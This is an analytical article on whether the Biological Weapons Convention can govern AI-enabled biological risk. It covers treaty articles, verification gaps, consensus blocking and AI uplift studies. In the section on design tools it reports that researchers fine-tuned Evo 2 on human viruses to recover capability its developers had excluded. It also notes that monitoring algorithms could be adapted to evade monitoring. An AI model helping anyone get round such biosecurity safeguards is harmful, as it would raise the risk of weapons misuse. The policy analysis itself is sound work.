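# Critiques of the Biological Weapons Convention as a forum for governing AI-enabled biological risk

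## What the Biological Weapons Convention does and how AI affects biological risk

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 States Parties, the countries bound by it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs overview *Biological Weapons Convention*.

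Diplomats and researchers disagree over whether the Convention can deal with AI-enabled biological risk, the risk that AI systems make it easier to develop or use biological weapons. Critics point out that the Convention has no system for checking compliance, has a very small secretariat, and decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Defenders can reply that no other multilateral forum deals with every side of the biological weapons problem, a claim made in UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting in Geneva that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop such weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*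 (2026) argues that any measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

### What the States Parties promise

Under Article I, States Parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, does not rely on a list of forbidden germs. A state laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but its government is in breach if the laboratory grows the bacterium in amounts that no peaceful purpose explains. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins.

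Article I also covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies to an organism designed with software just as it does to a natural one. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes that using AI does not change whether the Convention applies. However, Krasny (2024), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reads the words "no justification" as a reference to intent, which is hard to prove unless somebody has also taken concrete steps towards a weapon. Krasny also notes that none of the operative articles expressly forbids *using* biological weapons. States Parties have filled that gap with a shared understanding, reaffirmed in 2016, that hostile use is in effect a violation of Article I.

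Under Article III, states may not transfer these weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". They also may not assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. UNODA's overview paraphrases this second list as "anyone", which is broader than the text because the treaty names only those three. The difference matters a little more when the help is a chatbot's advice to a private person.

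The convention applies to private individuals mainly through Article IV, which requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Krasny explains that in practice this means criminal law, supplemented by softer tools such as biosafety guidance and codes of conduct for scientists. Governments choose the details.

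A state that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also lodge a complaint, with evidence, with the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, and all States Parties have promised to cooperate if it does. The Council's five permanent members all belong to the Convention and can each veto an investigation, so a complaint against one of them or a close ally is unlikely to succeed.

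Under Article X, States Parties promise each other the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and they have a right to take part in it. This is what they get in return for giving up biological weapons, and they still disagree about it. At the August 2026 talks in Geneva, exporting countries wanted to keep sovereign control over what they ship, while importing countries wanted a remedy when suppliers refuse them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. A proposal to restrict access to AI tools for biology would probably lead to the same dispute.

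### The Convention's bodies and the missing inspectorate

States Parties take their main decisions at Review Conferences, normally held every five years. At these meetings they agree on how to interpret the Convention's articles, and Article XII requires them to consider new science and technology. The tenth conference is due in 2027, and a Working Group is drafting recommendations for it.

The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the secretariat in Geneva, began work in 2007 to provide administrative support (UN Geneva, *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons*, 2007). Its staff run the meetings, match requests for assistance with offers, encourage more countries to join, and circulate the confidence-building measures. These are yearly reports that States Parties agreed on in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (UNODA, *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building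 Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention*). Governments report on research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. None of the six forms is about AI models. UNODA found in 2024 that only a little over half of the States Parties report regularly. Nobody is responsible for checking the reports they submit.

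The BWC is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which legally requires its members to declare relevant activities, whereas reporting under the BWC is a political commitment. The chemical treaty also has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors made 200 visits to chemical industry sites in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Member states approved a 2026 OPCW budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025), while the BWC's budget is just over $2.1 million a year.

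The BWC has no body of its own that can produce findings like those of the OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons. In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chemical cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016. But inspection has also fallen short in Syria. Inspectors have identified 26 problems in the country's declarations since it joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and 7 have been resolved. When a team reached a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials said the cylinders had left a month earlier, reportedly for a scrapyard. The OPCW's Director-General also told governments that its secretariat has no authority to act on its own initiative on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

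The two treaties overlap on toxins, poisons that living things make. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. The OPCW's Director-General replied that using any toxin to kill is a chemical weapons matter, whatever its source, and that states could also take it up under the BWC. No second treaty covers viruses and bacteria. The chemical treaty's system of inspections would be hard to apply to them, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a microbe from a tiny sample, which leaves inspectors little to count.

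CBW Events concedes that the Convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but gives it a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared. The treaty's share of the credit is hard to determine, since governments and terrorists may have avoided biological weapons partly because they are hard to make. If so, the Convention has depended on a technical barrier, and it matters whether AI lowers that barrier.

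### General-purpose models as advisers

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, would contribute advice. It can gather scientific literature, plan experiments and suggest why one went wrong. Researchers measure this contribution as "uplift", the ability a person gains beyond what ordinary tools such as internet search give them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes early results that were mostly reassuring. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND had teams draft attack plans with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

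Later results differ greatly between computer tasks and laboratory work. In a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant computer tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This effect is much larger than the early tests found, although the ratio doesn't show how often the novices were right. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own fields.

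In laboratory work, by contrast, access to language models did not significantly improve novices' rate of completing tasks in a randomised trial with 153 participants. The tasks stood in for parts of a virus-engineering workflow, and the models dated from mid-2025. Novices with access did get modestly further through the intermediate steps. This trial is probably the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, but a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and developers have since replaced the models it tested with considerably stronger ones.

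Although the researchers have not agreed, several leading developers have taken the precaution of releasing their most advanced models with additional safeguards against biological and other weapons misuse, according to *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological parts. These tools are best suited to people who already know some biology, so the worry is less about novices than about skilled people who could use them to make biological agents more dangerous than those found in nature.

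In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that current or near-term AI tools could help design toxins and other biomolecules, according to Sundaram. The Academies also judged that the tools of the time could not modify pathogens to make them more harmful or create new viruses, and they knew of no datasets for training a model to do so. That assessment is now partly out of date, because researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues note, however, that workable designs have so far stayed close to known sequences and that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the Working Group, cited reports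 of AI-designed viruses when he opened its August 2026 session in Geneva.

These tools are also widely available. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Once someone has downloaded a fully open-source tool, no company can refuse their requests. Leaving dangerous data out of training offers only limited protection. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later trained the model further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability.

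Language models can now operate other software, which also makes the distinction between advisers and design tools less clear. People who could not use a design tool on their own may increasingly be able to ask a chatbot to use it for them. On the ABC-Bench benchmark, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts that an OpenAI model had written assembled DNA correctly.

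### Why the evidence is contested

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, considers AI-assisted bioweapons a distant possibility and stresses that tacit skills mattered in past state and non-state programmes. Sundaram also doubts that a chatbot's instructions would be enough, because a weapon needs repeated physical testing.

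The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo but killed nobody. Krasny attributes the failure partly to the choice of an unsuitable strain and partly to rivalry between the heads of the cult's biological and chemical programmes. Better advice from a chatbot might have corrected the choice of strain, but it seems less likely to have resolved the rivalry.

Chan and colleagues, however, describe a recent analysis which argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and which found that frontier models can accurately guide a user through the laboratory recovery of a known virus. This finding concerns the quality of the guidance, which a novice would still have to carry out. Sundaram, who takes this barrier seriously, expects that automation and standardised methods could lower it.

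The effect of AI assistance also depends on who uses it. A lone amateur gains information but still needs practical skill and equipment. An organised group can pool its members' skills to turn information into capacity. A state programme already has experts, so its relative gain is smaller, but Chan and colleagues think even a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms.

The critics' question of whether the BWC is the right forum for this risk therefore has three parts. If state programmes are the main danger, the
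 question is whether the Convention can check compliance and take decisions when its members disagree. If the main danger is private users and freely downloadable tools, the question is whether a treaty between governments can reach the people who build and use AI. A weak treaty might still be better than the alternatives, so critics also need to show that another instrument does better. The alternatives are AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities), export controls, and DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their orders and customers.

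## Whether the Convention can check compliance and take decisions

The Convention's institutional weaknesses matter a great deal if the main worry is a government using AI in a secret weapons programme. Guterres raised some of the critics' points in his message to the Working Group on 7 December 2026. He said the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported. He also credited the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years.

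### The failed protocol and the dual-use problem

States Parties came closest to a verification system in the 1990s, when the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty binding the states that joined it. The draft provided for mandatory declarations of relevant facilities, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. A number of delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the group needed consensus, so its work stopped, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group.

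The protocol's collapse is good evidence of how much one powerful government can block, but weaker evidence that verification cannot work, because the protocol never entered into force and inspectors never used it.

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts on the Convention increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, because the equipment and processes that produce a medicine can also produce a weapon. The general purpose criterion adds to the difficulty by making legality depend on purpose, and an inspector who counts the tanks in a factory can't tell from them what the owner plans to do. AI probably makes verification somewhat harder, because design work on a computer is less visible to an inspector than work in a laboratory. But a state would still need buildings, staff and materials to make and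 test whatever it designed.

Fluegel writes that an observer cannot "immediately distinguish" legitimate research from a covert programme. This is a strong objection to relying on a single visit, but a weaker one to combining declarations, repeated visits and open sources over several years. Such a system could make a hidden programme riskier to run, even if it never proved that a country has none.

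Researchers have started to work out what such a system would detect. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, organised an event with the ISU in Geneva in August 2026, where speakers presented a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. The study borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards, in which analysts map the routes a country could take to a weapon, list what an outsider could observe along each route, and ask which monitoring measures would detect those signs. The two teams applied this method to hypothetical biological weapons scenarios, tested the existing confidence-building measures against them, and found practical gaps.

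That result counts against the claim that nothing about a biological programme is observable, and it allows negotiators to compare measures by the confidence they give, their intrusiveness and their cost. But it also confirms that the yearly reports, the Convention's only routine source of information, would miss important signs. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the study cannot show how a real government would behave during an actual inspection.

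### The American proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the US government had resisted verification for more than two decades. He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the proposal, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

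In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the disarmament analyst Jean Pascal Zanders describes a lunchtime event that the US delegation held in Geneva on 15 December 2025, and finds almost no detail in what was presented. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and attribute outbreaks, and improve DNA synthesis screening. Most of these uses concern what governments do at home. DiNanno mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of the speech, and did not connect it to AI. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that an AI verification system worked and kept states' confidence, the speakers sidestepped the question.

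Eleven days before that event, Fluegel had conceded that AI would not solve verification, but saw the speech's value as political. The United States, long lukewarm about strengthening the treaty, had volunteered to lead, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised other States Parties to propose projects Washington might like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and for their confidence-building reports. This would also partly fulfil Article X's promise of scientific exchange. Fluegel warned that the administration might lose interest if other states did not respond quickly.

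Events so far have favoured Zanders's reading. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the Working Group's session in December 2025, and in August 2026 its delegates were still raising questions about the words "legally binding" in the draft text on verification, CBW Events reported. The talk of an opening had some basis, since Zanders could recall only three earlier visits by an American official of DiNanno's rank or above in his 29 years of attending these meetings. But the attention has not visibly changed the American negotiating position.

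Smaller uses of AI look more realistic. Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are developing a model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and raises an alarm if the strain seems to have changed. A change could mean that somebody has substituted a strain that produces a harmful agent. The project, called VERIBIO, is at an early stage. It aims to keep manufacturing details confidential, which matters because the fear of exposing trade secrets was one of the American objections in 2001. A government would still have to allow the monitoring system into the factory.

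AI could also compare the yearly reports with one another and with published research. But a scientific adviser from the US Department of Energy told the December event that an AI tool's reliability depends critically on the quality of its input. In verification, the state under suspicion supplies much of that input. If that state omits or falsifies information, the system could lend credibility to a false declaration. States would also have to trust whoever built the model, and Russia or China would have little reason to accept an accusation based on American software.

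### A secretariat of four

The Ninth Review Conference increased the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) from three staff members to four, according to the Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Descriptions that give three are out of date, though the extra post hardly changes the argument. The official report of the December 2025 meeting names five ISU officers and an intern, so voluntary contributions may be paying for at least one of them. The Unit is housed in a UN office, but States Parties fund it entirely.

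The Unit organises up to 15 days of Working Group sessions and a three-day annual meeting each year, on top of its work on assistance, membership and the confidence-building reports. It is busy enough that during the December 2025 negotiations an intern, whom CBW Events called the "unsung hero of the week", edited the live draft on the screen while delegates argued over it.

A staff of this size could not carry out inspections, since the Convention's whole budget is a small fraction of what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends on verification alone. Even desk work would be hard. As of September 2025, the record number of confidence-building reports was 113, or about 28 for each of the four staff members, who would have to read them between meetings. The Unit could not also keep track of what hundreds of biological design tools can do, or test any of them.

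But money is only part of the explanation. States Parties have never asked the Unit to judge the reports, and more staff would not give it the authority to do so. The secretariat is small mostly because governments have been willing to let it do little.

A defender can also point out that other organizations hold much of the expertise and that a small secretariat can draw on it. The World Health Organization has a tool that governments use to assess gaps in their own biological risk management. RAND has a project that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, which is close to the technical assessment the Convention lacks. UNIDIR and the ISU told diplomats about both in August 2026. This is a reasonable way to keep States Parties informed, but it helps less with checking compliance, because a think tank cannot demand entry to a laboratory or require a government to answer its questions.

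New tasks would also need new money, which States Parties are reluctant to commit. The Working Group has been negotiating a trust fund for cooperation with poorer countries. India recalled in August 2026 that the fund was originally going to be financed by compulsory contributions, and that delegates had moved to voluntary ones to try to reach consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors that are not States Parties. Barring such donors would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues more generally that new mechanisms will matter only if states give them resources and expertise.

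### How one government can stop a meeting

The annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 was scheduled for three days but ended after one. Russia repeated its procedural objections from the previous two years about how observers could take part. The chair, Ambassador Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for 90 minutes of consultations, then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Many submitted their planned speeches in writing.

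The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates adopted the agenda but failed to agree on the programme of work and the rules of procedure. Zanders writes that Russia blocked the agenda, but the effect was much the same, because delegates could not hold a substantive debate without rules. Among the items they dropped were the Convention's finances and the ISU's annual report, which States Parties have not properly discussed since 2022. An argument about observers has therefore helped to keep governments from discussing the secretariat that critics complain about. The meeting did agree on dates for 2026.

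Russia is the most frequent example, but not the only one. The United States halted the protocol talks in 2001, and CBW Events describes Iran repeatedly reopening settled points in December 2025. In August 2026, the United States alone refused to accept compromise wording on how to choose scientific experts. A change in Russian policy would therefore not end the problem.

Requiring consensus makes sense when a measure depends on the cooperation of the states most likely to object. If a majority voted for inspections, a government that had voted against them could still keep the inspectors out, and the vote would have achieved little. This argument is much weaker when states are deciding who may attend meetings as an observer.

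### What the Working Group has agreed and left open

The ISU calculated that by the end of its August 2026 session the Working Group had settled 93.5% of the text of its final report, either formally or in informal talks. This figure makes the negotiations look closer to finished than they were. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails, and on the first day of the session several delegations publicly refused to accept wording they had agreed to in private. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies, so that talks on the rest could continue.

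The clearest progress was on a science and technology mechanism, which would give States Parties regular advice on developments such as AI. It would consist mainly of a Review Group open to every State Party and a smaller Reporting Committee to do the in-depth technical work. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. Experts would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

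In August delegates agreed that the Review Group would report every year, with a compilation for each Review Conference. Some had wanted only the Review Conference, which meets every five years, to consider the reports. That would have made them nearly useless for AI. No Review Conference has met since the ninth, which was still under way in Geneva when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

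Yearly advice would answer one of Guterres's three complaints. The mechanism would have no power to act on what it found, and speakers at the UNIDIR event agreed that any such body should remain strictly advisory. Delegates left open what should happen if an expert fails to declare a conflict of interest. This gap could become a serious problem with AI, because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

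The draft would create another working group, open to all States Parties, to develop measures for checking compliance. By the end of the August session, States had settled almost all of the wording on what the group might discuss, but they still disagreed over whether the resulting arrangements could be legally binding. Even full agreement on the draft would therefore only start a new negotiation about verification, with no date for inspections or similar measures to begin.

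Delegates made a little progress on transfer controls. They accepted a paragraph on restricting transfers after rewriting it to refer to what earlier Review Conferences had said, and they agreed on one of its two sub-paragraphs. The underlying dispute between exporters and importers continues.

The Working Group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five working days left, so its outcome was still unknown when Guterres's message was played. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and states would be back where they were in 2021. The chair has also suggested ways for the 2027 Review Conference to put some decisions into effect at once, since they might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032. At the present pace of AI development, waiting that long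 would come close to leaving the subject to others.

Some delegates have begun to raise the possibility of a different forum. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious candidate. It has no counterpart to the Convention's Article X, so negotiators could discuss investigations and scientific advice without balancing them against a cooperation mechanism. However, its ban on use would be a poor basis for monitoring research and development, which AI is most likely to affect.

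### Letting willing states go ahead

Another way to avoid a veto is to let willing states adopt new measures among themselves and allow others to join later. Article XI of the Convention already provides for something similar. An amendment takes effect once a majority of States Parties (95 of 189) have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept. The confidence-building measures also work a little like an opt-in scheme in practice, since about 60% of members reported in the record year and the rest faced no penalty.

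An opt-in group could try out visits to its members' laboratories, share assessments of AI tools and show whether the methods work before anyone asks a reluctant government to accept them. Its members could start without waiting for Russia or Iran to agree.

A state with a secret programme would stay out of an opt-in scheme. The scheme would then provide information only about the countries that worried the others least, although a refusal to join might attract some suspicion. Countries outside the group could also see it as a club of rich exporters. India asked in August for any verification arrangements to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties", a condition that would be hard for an opt-in scheme to meet.

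For AI, the value of such a group would depend heavily on which countries joined. It could still do useful work on AI tools without Russia, but without the United States it would lack the home government of most of the leading AI developers. The United States is among the countries that have been wary of binding commitments.

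## Whether a treaty between states can reach AI developers and private users

The Convention binds only governments, and adding inspectors or making decisions easier would not change that. But companies and universities build many of the AI tools that worry biosecurity experts, and private people use them. Rimsha Malik, a security researcher, objects that "algorithms do not breach treaties" in *Governing the Unseen* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026).

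Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, a company that builds a model to design medicines has a peaceful justification, however much the model could help somebody make a weapon. Malik argues that AI has made capability strategically important, while the Convention rests on the assumption that danger begins with malicious intent. Malik overstates this by saying that the treaty forbids results but not what enables them, since it also bans development and assistance to other states. But neither ban specifies how a government should handle a dangerous tool with a peaceful purpose.

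### Giordano's five deficits

*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) divides the problem into five "deficits", though Giordano still calls the Convention the cornerstone of biological weapons governance. Giordano directs a centre on disruptive technology at the US National Defense University.

Two of the five, the lack of verification and the dispute over Article X, would exist without AI. Both are mostly problems between governments, although Giordano warns that someone could adapt compliance-monitoring algorithms to evade monitoring.

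Giordano's points about definitions, private actors and digital transfers support the objection more directly. The treaty's broad definition has lasted through half a century of new science, but it leaves governments to argue about when gene editing or automated fermentation stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for a weapon. Many more people outside government can now take part in biotechnology. They can also transfer sensitive knowledge as genetic sequence data, laboratory protocols or scripts for lab robots, or as a service from a contract laboratory. For AI, the point about digital transfers is probably the most serious, because a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which a user needs to run it) are a digital file.

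### Three cases

How far the objection holds depends on who is doing what and on how States Parties interpret the treaty. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) sets out their interpretation article by article. They last agreed on a declaration of this kind in 2016. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that delegates failed to reach consensus on a new one, so no agreed interpretation takes account of today's AI.

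In case A, a government secretly uses a biological design tool in a weapons programme, which Article I forbids. The 2011 reading applies the article to relevant fields outside the life sciences, which should include computing. It is less clear when the breach begins. Designing an agent on a computer for use in a weapon is arguably already "developing" it, but the 2011 document does not say so, and the government could call its files defensive research. A second government that knowingly lent the programme a design tool or computing power would also breach Article III. Article IV adds little, because the government would be policing itself. The treaty therefore fits case A well, but it is hard to find out what the government is doing.

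Article I does not forbid a company from publishing the weights of a capable biological model so that other researchers can design medicines. The company is not a party to the treaty, the weights are not a biological agent or toxin, and the purpose is peaceful.

Article III looks more promising, since States Parties agreed in 2011 that its ban on transfers covers recipients "at the international, national or sub-national levels". But the ban applies only to the items listed in Article I, and a model for designing medicines is not one of them. States Parties also called in 2011 for export controls that allow relevant transfers only when the intended use is lawful, but when a company offers a model for public download, officials have no particular recipient whose intentions they can check. In the same document, States Parties said that governments should not use Article III to restrict transfers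 for peaceful purposes, and a country that wanted the model would surely cite this to oppose a restriction.

That leaves the government's duty under Article IV to prevent banned activities on its territory. One government could reasonably conclude that it should test or license such models before release, while another could do nothing and claim, with some plausibility, that it had complied. Case B is the critics' best example because the Convention neither forbids the release nor specifies how a responsible government should respond.

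When a private person asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon, the Convention places no direct duty on that person or on the chatbot's owner. Article III's ban on assistance doesn't apply either, because it doesn't cover help to private persons.

Article IV is more useful here. In 2011 States Parties called on each other to apply their criminal laws, where their constitutions allow, to their nationals anywhere in the world, including "legal persons" such as companies. Someone who starts making a biological weapon should therefore face prosecution in any country with proper laws. But Article IV doesn't specify whether a chatbot's owner must test the model before release, refuse a request for help, keep a record of it or tell the police, which are the steps that might stop the person early.

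### What governments already have to do

Defenders of the Convention reply that the ban covers biological agents no matter how they were designed. That argument settles most of the legal question in case A but doesn't help with case B, where nobody has made an agent.

Treaties commonly bind states and reach companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds only states, yet its inspectors visit private chemical plants because its members agreed to allow it. BWC members have never agreed on what Article IV requires them to demand of an AI company, so the treaty's weakness on this point can't simply be that it is between governments.

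The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) fills part of this gap. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds all UN members, including those outside the Convention. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting these activities, taking part in them as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them. These requirements are more specific than Article IV and fit case C well, at least for the person asking. In most legal systems, the company whose chatbot answered would probably not count as an accomplice if no one there knew the person's purpose.

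Resolution 1540 could matter for case B as well. It obliges governments to control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design biological weapons, but only if that technology is covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement or appears on a national control list. A biological design tool that nobody has listed therefore falls outside this duty. A government could list one without waiting for consensus in Geneva, and would then have to maintain appropriate controls over it, including export controls.

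The resolution's weakness is that governments decide which measures are "appropriate" and report on them to a committee of the Security Council. Giordano notes that compliance is uneven, and proposes that the Convention's members develop detailed benchmarks for laboratory licensing, the oversight of high-containment laboratories, and enforcement. Poorer countries would get help to meet them. Giordano doesn't extend these benchmarks to AI developers, but the members could add one for testing biological models before release. This is probably the most practical of Giordano's five remedies, because the legal duty already exists.

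States Parties have so far been much vaguer. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) says they should consider national circumstances and relevant international instruments when developing measures against the misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies". It leaves the measures to each government, and its section on science and technology does not mention AI.

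Defenders can also point to the Convention's wide membership, which includes the United States and China. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 190 States Parties since Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, while the UN's overview gives 189. Wide membership matters for open models, which people can download almost anywhere, because a small group of like-minded countries cannot set rules for a developer or user outside it. But it only binds more states to the duties a treaty already contains, and in case B the duty is vague.

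### Keeping the definition or widening it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published two papers in November 2025 that disagree about whether the Convention's definition of a biological weapon is part of the problem. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding favor keeping the definition because it already covers AI-designed pathogens. They see the difficulty as proving the purpose.

A broad definition has also allowed governments to disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention did not cover insects.

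Bijl and colleagues propose a framework that uses signs an inspector can observe to assess a laboratory or production site on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. An unjustified stock of a dangerous agent would count against the site, as would a missing biosafety committee, poor records or a refusal of audits. Each indicator gets a score from 1 to 4, and the average places the site in one of four tiers. A site in Tier 4 could face a formal investigation. A poor score might reflect carelessness, so it wouldn't amount to a direct accusation that a government is making weapons. Bijl and colleagues hope this would make the system easier to accept.

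Averaging the scores is a weakness, because a laboratory with the worst score for technical risk and the best for the other three would average 1.75, close to Tier 2, which Bijl and colleagues describe as likely peaceful. A well-organised weapons programme with convincing paperwork might get a similar score. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles, including fears of espionage, disputes over what "negligence" means, and a lack of trained auditors. They also admit that combining safety with security could blur the line between an accident and a violation.

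For AI, the framework's larger limitation is that it assesses places where people do biological work. It could help with case A and with any laboratory that a private person tried to use in case C, but it would hardly apply to the company in case B, which may have no laboratory.

Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, propose widening the definition of biological weapons. They worry about engineered microbes that damage materials such as steel and concrete, and about cyberattacks on biological facilities, such as a hacker altering the sequence that a DNA synthesis company is about to print. They would define agents to include those that harm "inanimate entities", and weapons to include "digital systems, computer code" designed to help produce or use such agents for hostile purposes.

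The first change may be unnecessary, because Article I does not require an agent to cause disease, although States Parties have tended to speak of harm to humans, animals and plants. The second would bring some software clearly within the Convention, such as a model modified to design weapons. But the phrase "for hostile purposes" keeps the existing test, so the peaceful company in case B would still be outside it. The new wording would also cover attacks that disrupt the supply of a critical biological product, such as the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Borkar and colleagues cite because it halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck. Governments would therefore have to discuss cyberwarfare, which could be difficult because they have struggled to agree even on observers.

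Borkar and colleagues also propose a "functional harm" principle, under which regulators would examine any technology that could cause strategic disruption, whatever its purpose. This comes closer to addressing case B than either new definition, but it would also cover much ordinary biotechnology unless regulators set a high threshold.

As a compromise, Giordano suggests keeping the general ban and adding a "living" annex that States Parties would update on a regular schedule. The annex would contain a shared vocabulary for new technologies, categories of risk, and signs of suspicious activity. Giordano also suggests that states voluntarily invite each other's experts to visit their laboratories. An annex that named particular AI capabilities would give Article IV some of the detail it lacks. Judging by the Working Group's record, though, States Parties could take years to agree on the first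 edition.

### Proposals aimed at AI developers

Cassidy Nelson, one of three experts in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, wants the Convention's codes of conduct to cover AI engineers. The BWC Working Group draft encourages voluntary codes and welcomes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code for scientists that Nelson finds "heavily oriented towards wet-lab scientists", meaning those who work at a laboratory bench. Nelson would add AI and computational biology professionals to the draft and have governments encourage their AI companies to adopt similar codes for training and releasing biological models.

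A code is inexpensive and doesn't put any government's secrets at risk, so it has a better chance of consensus than most proposals. In case B, it would give the company a standard to consult before publishing. But companies could ignore it, and one developer's restraint doesn't stop others from undoing it. Outside researchers, for example, restored part of the ability that Evo 2's developers had left out.

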